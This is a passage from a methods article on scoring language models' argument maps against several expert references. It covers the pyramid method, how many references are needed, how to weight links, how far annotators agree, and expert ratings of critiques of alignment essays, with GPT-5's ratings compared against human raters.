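A merged map lets the grader use any single-reference score unchanged. The simplest ways to merge are to keep everything that any expert included, or to keep only what every expert included. Neither works well for links. Keeping everything produces the hybrid, and Expert A's map has a link F1 of only 0.67 against it, while Expert B's has 0.80. Keeping only what the experts share leaves one link, from s to c, so p and q stay in the map but support nothing.

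Experts can instead meet and agree on a map. *Guidelines for the Annotation and Visualization of Legal Argumentation Structures* describes such a process for court judgments. Annotators first agree how to divide the text, then label its clauses, and meet if they disagree on more than 10% of them. They then add the links, and an arbitrator reviews the final graph. They don't label clauses as premises or conclusions, because a program can work that out from the links.

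The annotators also keep every earlier version, which is worth copying because an agreed map may reflect which expert argued more persistently. Without the earlier versions, nobody can tell whether a claim such as r was obvious to everyone or the result of a compromise.

### The pyramid method

Researchers who evaluate summaries have the same problem, since two people can write equally good summaries with different content. Nenkova and Passonneau introduced the pyramid method for this in 2004, and *The Pyramid Method* (Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown, 2007) describes it more fully.

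Several people summarise the same articles. Annotators then look for content units, which are pieces of meaning, each no longer than a clause, that summaries may word differently. A unit's weight is the number of summaries that contain it. In one example, six people summarised news about an industrial espionage case. All six said that a manager called Lopez left General Motors for Volkswagen, so that unit has a weight of 6. Three gave the date, March 1993, so that unit has a weight of 3. The method is called the pyramid method because usually a few units appear in every summary and many appear in only one.

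To score a new summary, the annotators find its units in the pyramid and add up their weights. They then divide by the highest total that a summary of a given size could earn:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i i \times D_i}{\text{Max}(X)}$$

Here *D*ᵢ is the number of units with weight *i* in the summary under test, and Max(*X*) is the highest total weight of any *X* units in the pyramid. In the original score, which works like precision, *X* is the number of units in the summary under test, including any that aren't in the pyramid. In the modified score, which works like recall, *X* is the average number of units in the reference summaries.

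The modified score correlated more closely than the original with two judges' ratings of summaries at the 2005 Document Understanding Conference, an evaluation of summarisation systems. Its correlations were 0.81 and 0.90, compared with 0.77 and 0.86 for the original. The modified score also takes less work, because annotators don't have to count units that are missing from the pyramid.

The same calculation works for the claims in an argument map. Claims p, q, s and c appear in both experts' maps and have a weight of 2, while r has a weight of 1, for a total of 9. Model M includes p, q, r and c, so it scores 7, and Model N includes p and c, so it scores 4. The experts' maps average 4.5 claims, and the best possible total at that size is 8.5, from the four claims with a weight of 2 plus half of r.

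| Map | Weight earned | Best total for the map's own size | Best total for the experts' average size | Total of all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model M | 7 | 7/9 = 0.78 | 7/8.5 = 0.82 | 7/9 = 0.78 |
| Model N | 4 | 4/6 = 0.67 | 4/8.5 = 0.47 | 4/9 = 0.44 |
| Only c | 2 | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/8.5 = 0.24 | 2/9 = 0.22 |

Dividing by the best total for the map's own size is a poor choice for argument maps. It gives N a score of 0.67 even though N leaves out two of the four claims the experts agree on, and it gives full marks to a map that contains only the conclusion. The other two denominators avoid both problems.

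None of the three scores would drop if M's author added ten more irrelevant claims. M already has as many claims as the whole pyramid, so the best possible total stays at 9. This matters less for summaries, because they have a word limit and their pyramids are much larger than any one summary. An argument map has no length limit, so the grader should report precision alongside the weighted score. If a claim in either expert's map counts as correct, M's precision is 4/5 and N's is 2/3.

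### How many references are enough

Nenkova and colleagues tested how much the scores depend on who wrote the references. They collected ten 100-word summaries for each of three sets of news articles and scored every summary against pyramids of different sizes built from the others. With a single reference, one summary could score from about 0.3 to almost 0.8, depending on who wrote the reference.

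They then took the scores from nine references as correct and treated two summaries as equal if their scores differed by less than 0.06. They counted how often comparing two summaries with a smaller pyramid, built from fewer references, led to a different result. In a separate test, they ranked five summaries with each smaller pyramid and correlated that ranking with the one from nine references.

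| References | Wrong verdict on a pair | Better summary ranked as worse | Correlation with the nine-reference ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 8% | 0.41 |
| 2 | 26% | 3% | 0.65 |
| 3 | 18% | 1% | 0.77 |
| 4 | 14% | 0% | 0.87 |
| 5 | 10% | 0% | 1.00 |

Nenkova and colleagues conclude that four or five references balance effort and stability well. But the smaller pyramids share summaries with the nine-reference pyramid, so they were bound to agree with it more as they grew. Comparing two pyramids built from summaries by entirely different writers would be a harder test.

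Teufel and van Halteren had earlier concluded that 20 to 30 references were necessary. They wanted an average rank correlation above 0.95 and counted every change in order, however close the scores. Nenkova and colleagues illustrate the effect of this with six imaginary systems whose scores run from 0.69 down to 0.64 under one pyramid and from 0.64 up to 0.69 under another. The rank correlation is −1, but by Nenkova and colleagues' standard all six are equal under both pyramids.

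For a benchmark, the stricter standard matters when two models have close scores. Besides adding experts, a team can add essays, because some of the error from one essay's experts averages out over many essays. Less of it averages out if the same two people map every essay. If both habitually leave out intermediate conclusions, models that do the same will have an advantage on every essay, so a team with a larger pool of experts should rotate them.

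Matching content to the pyramid introduces errors too. At the 2005 conference, pairs of untrained annotators matched the same summaries to a pyramid, and their agreement (alpha) ranged from 0.49 to 0.68. Their modified scores still correlated at 0.78 to 0.95, because different matches can add up to similar totals. This would help less with argument maps, since each link depends on two particular matches.

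### Weighting the links

The closest published method for links is by Huang and colleagues, who pooled the links that annotators drew for each news story and counted how many annotators drew each one, to find where they disagreed most. Nobody seems to have used such counts as weights when grading a model's argument map, so the following is a proposal.

After adding indirect links to every map, we can weight each link by the number of expert maps that contain it. In the invented argument, the links from p, q and s to c then each get a weight of 2. If we counted only direct links, only the link from s to c would get a weight of 2. The link from p to c would get 1 because Expert B connects p to c through r.

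The table shows what share of the total weight each map earns. The last column counts only links, direct or indirect, that appear in both experts' maps.

| Map | Direct links | Direct and indirect links | Only links both experts share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.57 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Expert B | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Model M | 0.43 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Model N | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.33 |

With indirect links included, M scores above Expert A. M's three links to and from r have a weight of only 1 each, but together they outweigh the missing link from s. Counting only shared links gives the right order. With more experts, we could count only the links that more than half of them include.

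The drawback is that a model gets no credit for a correct step that only a minority of experts wrote out. The score also measures only recall, so a map that puts all the claims in a single chain would get full marks. Measuring precision reveals the problem, because only six of the chain's ten direct and indirect links appear in either expert's map.

#### Implicit premises get too little weight

The pyramid method treats frequency as a sign of importance, but experts may leave out an essential premise because it seems obvious. Suppose five experts map the invented text. All of them include p, q and c, two include s, and two include r. The total weight is 19, and M, which omits s, still earns 17, or 0.89.

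Experts can also split the weight between different premises that fill the same gap. Two experts might add s, and the other three might write that good behaviour reveals a model's aims only if a model with other aims would behave differently. All five saw the gap, but neither premise gets a weight above 3.

Annotators can disagree even on simpler questions about what a text leaves out. For *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), five annotators looked for arguments with an unstated premise or conclusion. In the harder batches, they tended to agree that something was missing, but not on whether it was the premise or the conclusion.

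A grader could therefore assign the weight to the gap. If all five experts add a premise between r and c, closing that gap is worth 5 points, and a model gets them for any premise that makes the step from r to c valid, fits the text and isn't a bare conditional.

#### Testing whether two models differ

Nenkova and colleagues suggest treating each content unit as a separate yes-or-no result when comparing two systems. For maps, an essay with 30 reference claims would then give 30 observations instead of one score. But the claims in a map depend on one another: a model that misreads the main conclusion will probably miss several of its premises too. The test should resample whole essays to avoid overstating the certainty.

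### Expert agreement as the yardstick

To interpret M's average claim score of 0.73, the grader needs to know what a competent person would score. The grader can estimate this by scoring each expert's map against the other experts' maps. With five experts, this gives five human scores, each based on four references. The grader should score M's map against the same sets of four, because a fifth reference would raise M's best score.

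With only two experts, each can serve only as the other's reference, so there is one human score and no range.

| Score | Model M, average | Model N, average | Experts against each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim F1 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| Link F1, direct links | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Link F1, unmatched steps removed | 0.71 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

On direct links, M scores higher than the human score even though it lacks s. With Expert B's extra step removed, M scores well below the experts. A poor measure can therefore make a model look as good as an expert just by lowering the experts' scores.

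Claims and links also need separate measures of human agreement. *Towards Comprehensive Argument Analysis in Education* (2025) reports that annotators of 226 Chinese essays reached a kappa of 0.95 on the boundaries of argument units, but 0.68 on the relations between those units. A model with a kappa of 0.75 on both tasks would be well below the annotators on boundaries and above them on relations.

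The human range can also be too wide to be useful. For *Swiss4Arg* (2026), annotators working in French, German and Italian marked up parallel versions of the same brochures. Agreement between pairs of annotators (alpha) ranged from 0.23 to 0.86 for components and from 0.30 to 0.83 for relations. The 0.23 came from an Italian annotator who agreed poorly with everyone else. Agreement between French and German annotators was mostly about as high as agreement within each of those teams, so language wasn't the main cause.

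A model could fall within that range by agreeing with people only as well as the weakest annotator did. Comparing it with the average expert is a stricter test, but an equal score doesn't mean equal quality, because an expert may lose points for harmless extra steps while a model loses the same number for leaving out premises. So a person should read the items that most experts include and the model lacks.

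### Poor annotators and rival readings

Weighting by headcount treats all the experts as equally good, as Nenkova and colleagues acknowledge for their summary writers. Peldszus and Stede (2013), in *Ranking the annotators*, looked for ways to separate good annotators from bad ones. They asked 26 students to map 23 short German texts, each written for the experiment and divided into five segments. The students were required to take part, and had a five-minute introduction and about half an hour to read the guidelines.

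For complete maps, kappa was only 0.38. Peldszus and Stede then ranked the students by how well they identified each text's central claim, and kappa for the six best was 0.69. Some of the others had nearly always chosen the first segment as the central claim. This ranking requires the correct central claims, but those are much easier to prepare than full reference maps.

A second method compares each student's label frequencies with the group average, so it doesn't require correct maps. One student labelled 34 segments as support for an objection, where the correct maps had five, and almost never labelled anything as an attack. Dropping the seven students furthest from the average raised kappa from 0.45 to 0.54 for labels that combine a segment's side in the debate with its function.

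The third method, clustering, is the most useful for essays with more than one reading. A program starts with each student in a separate group and repeatedly joins the groups that agree best. Here, one main group grew by one or two students at a time. If the students had followed two consistent interpretations of the guidelines, two large groups would have formed, each with high internal agreement. Peldszus and Stede conclude that the guidelines were not ambiguous and that the students differed mainly in skill or effort.

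The texts were written to be clear, so a real essay might well split its annotators into two groups with different readings. A grader could then average a model's scores within each group and use the higher average. To score well, the model would have to match one group's reading fairly well, and agreeing with a single expert would not be enough. This method would require many more experts than most projects can afford.

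The kappa of 0.69 also probably somewhat overstates how well good annotators agree. The clustering picked the same six students, but both methods chose them using the same 23 texts on which Peldszus and Stede report their agreement. Measuring the six students' agreement on a second set of texts would give a fairer figure.

Statistical methods can estimate each expert's reliability and the right answers together. A typical program starts from the majority answer, gives more weight to experts who often agree with it, recalculates the answers with those weights, and repeats until the answers stop changing. This can't determine which of two experts is better, and in a larger group it could give less weight to the one who notices an implicit premise the rest missed. It also assumes that each question has one right answer.

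### Experts rating critiques of arguments

The September 2025 dataset of rated conceptual arguments by Cooper and colleagues contains several experts' judgments of the kind of material an alignment benchmark would use. It has 951 critiques of 442 short texts on topics such as AI safety, decision theory and ethics. Six people gave 1,458 ratings, but Emery Cooper gave 946 of them, so most critiques have only one rater. The raters judged the critiques but did not map the arguments.

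Each critique gets seven scores from 0 to 1. Centrality is how much the text depends on the claims the critique attacks, and strength is how far the critique refutes them. The others cover correctness, clarity, irrelevant material, focus on a single issue and overall quality. To compare two sets of scores, Cooper and colleagues take a weighted average of the differences, with half the weight on overall quality. A result of 0 means the scores are identical.

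| Rater | Critiques compared | Rater's difference from Cooper | GPT-5's difference from Cooper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |
| Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |

All three people were closer to Cooper's first ratings than GPT-5, the best model tested, was. But this comparison uses one person as the reference, so a model that happened to share Cooper's habits would look better than her colleagues.

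#### How discussion changed the ratings

A smaller test used the average of several raters. Four people rated 52 critiques independently, and two more rated some of them. They then discussed their disagreements in meetings for seven or eight hours, and also in writing. They were told to change a rating only because of an argument about the critique itself, not because others disagreed.

The raters differed from the final average by 0.081 to 0.127 before the discussion and by 0.058 to 0.069 afterwards. GPT-5 differed by 0.169, so it seems to have done worse than every person's first attempt. But each person's ratings count towards the average, which makes people look closer to it than they are to their colleagues. With four raters, comparing each person only with the other three could increase the difference by up to a third, which would raise the 0.127 to about 0.17, level with GPT-5. On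 the 23 critiques that all six people rated, the largest first-attempt difference was 0.149, and GPT-5's was 0.153.

Rechecking ratings before discussion also helped. Cooper rechecked most of hers before the meetings, and her difference from the final average fell from 0.123 to 0.077. She could see the best language-model judges' ratings while doing this, but thought they helped little compared with the rechecking. Experts who map essays could also recheck their maps before meeting, which takes less time than a long discussion and keeps their judgments independent.

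Three large disagreements remained after the meetings. One was about how to interpret a text, one about how convincing an intuitive example was, and one about whether the text had already allowed for the critique's point. In the second case, the critique argued that a person born without legs is no freer to walk than one whose legs the government removed at birth. Its overall ratings were 0.35, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78. The average of 0.63 doesn't show that three people thought the critique fairly good and one did not.

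Differences of interpretation were perhaps the biggest source of hard-to-resolve disagreements. For example, the raters debated whether a blog post by Oesterheld, one of the six, had one main conclusion or several. Experts mapping that post could disagree about the map's top node, which would affect many of the links below it.

#### Why strength and centrality are multiplied

Raters often agreed on how much damage a critique did but divided it differently between centrality and strength. For example, a critique might show that a voting system fails a test but wrongly claim that the test is important. One rater could call the critique central but weak, because it doesn't show that the system fails an important test. Another could call it strong but marginal, because it does show that the system fails this test.

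Two raters, Cooper and Lukas, differed on the centrality and strength of one critique of approval voting but agreed closely on how far it refutes the text. Cooper gave it 0.50 for centrality and 0.67 for strength, and Lukas gave it 0.34 and 0.94. The products, which measure how far the critique refutes the text, are 0.34 and 0.32. Cooper and colleagues therefore use only the product when they score models.

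Adding indirect links before comparing Expert A's and Expert B's maps serves the same purpose as multiplying the two ratings, because it measures something the experts agree on.

### The missing benchmark

No public benchmark seems to offer several expert maps of the same AI alignment essays. The survey by Li and colleagues, which covers work up to September 2025, lists about 40 argument-mining datasets, none of which consists of AI alignment essays. The texts collected by Cooper and colleagues would be a practical place to start, since they are short and several already have more than one expert rater.

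Several expert maps would also allow a comparison that doesn't require matching claims. Ryu and colleagues instruct their pairwise faithfulness judge to declare a tie on accuracy if both reconstructions preserve the text's meaning and logical structure, so neither loses points just for being different. A grader could have such a judge compare the model's map with each expert's, without saying which is which, and then compare the results with those for pairs of experts. This would show whether the model's maps are as faithful as the experts', although the grader would still need to match claims to find out what a weaker map had left out.
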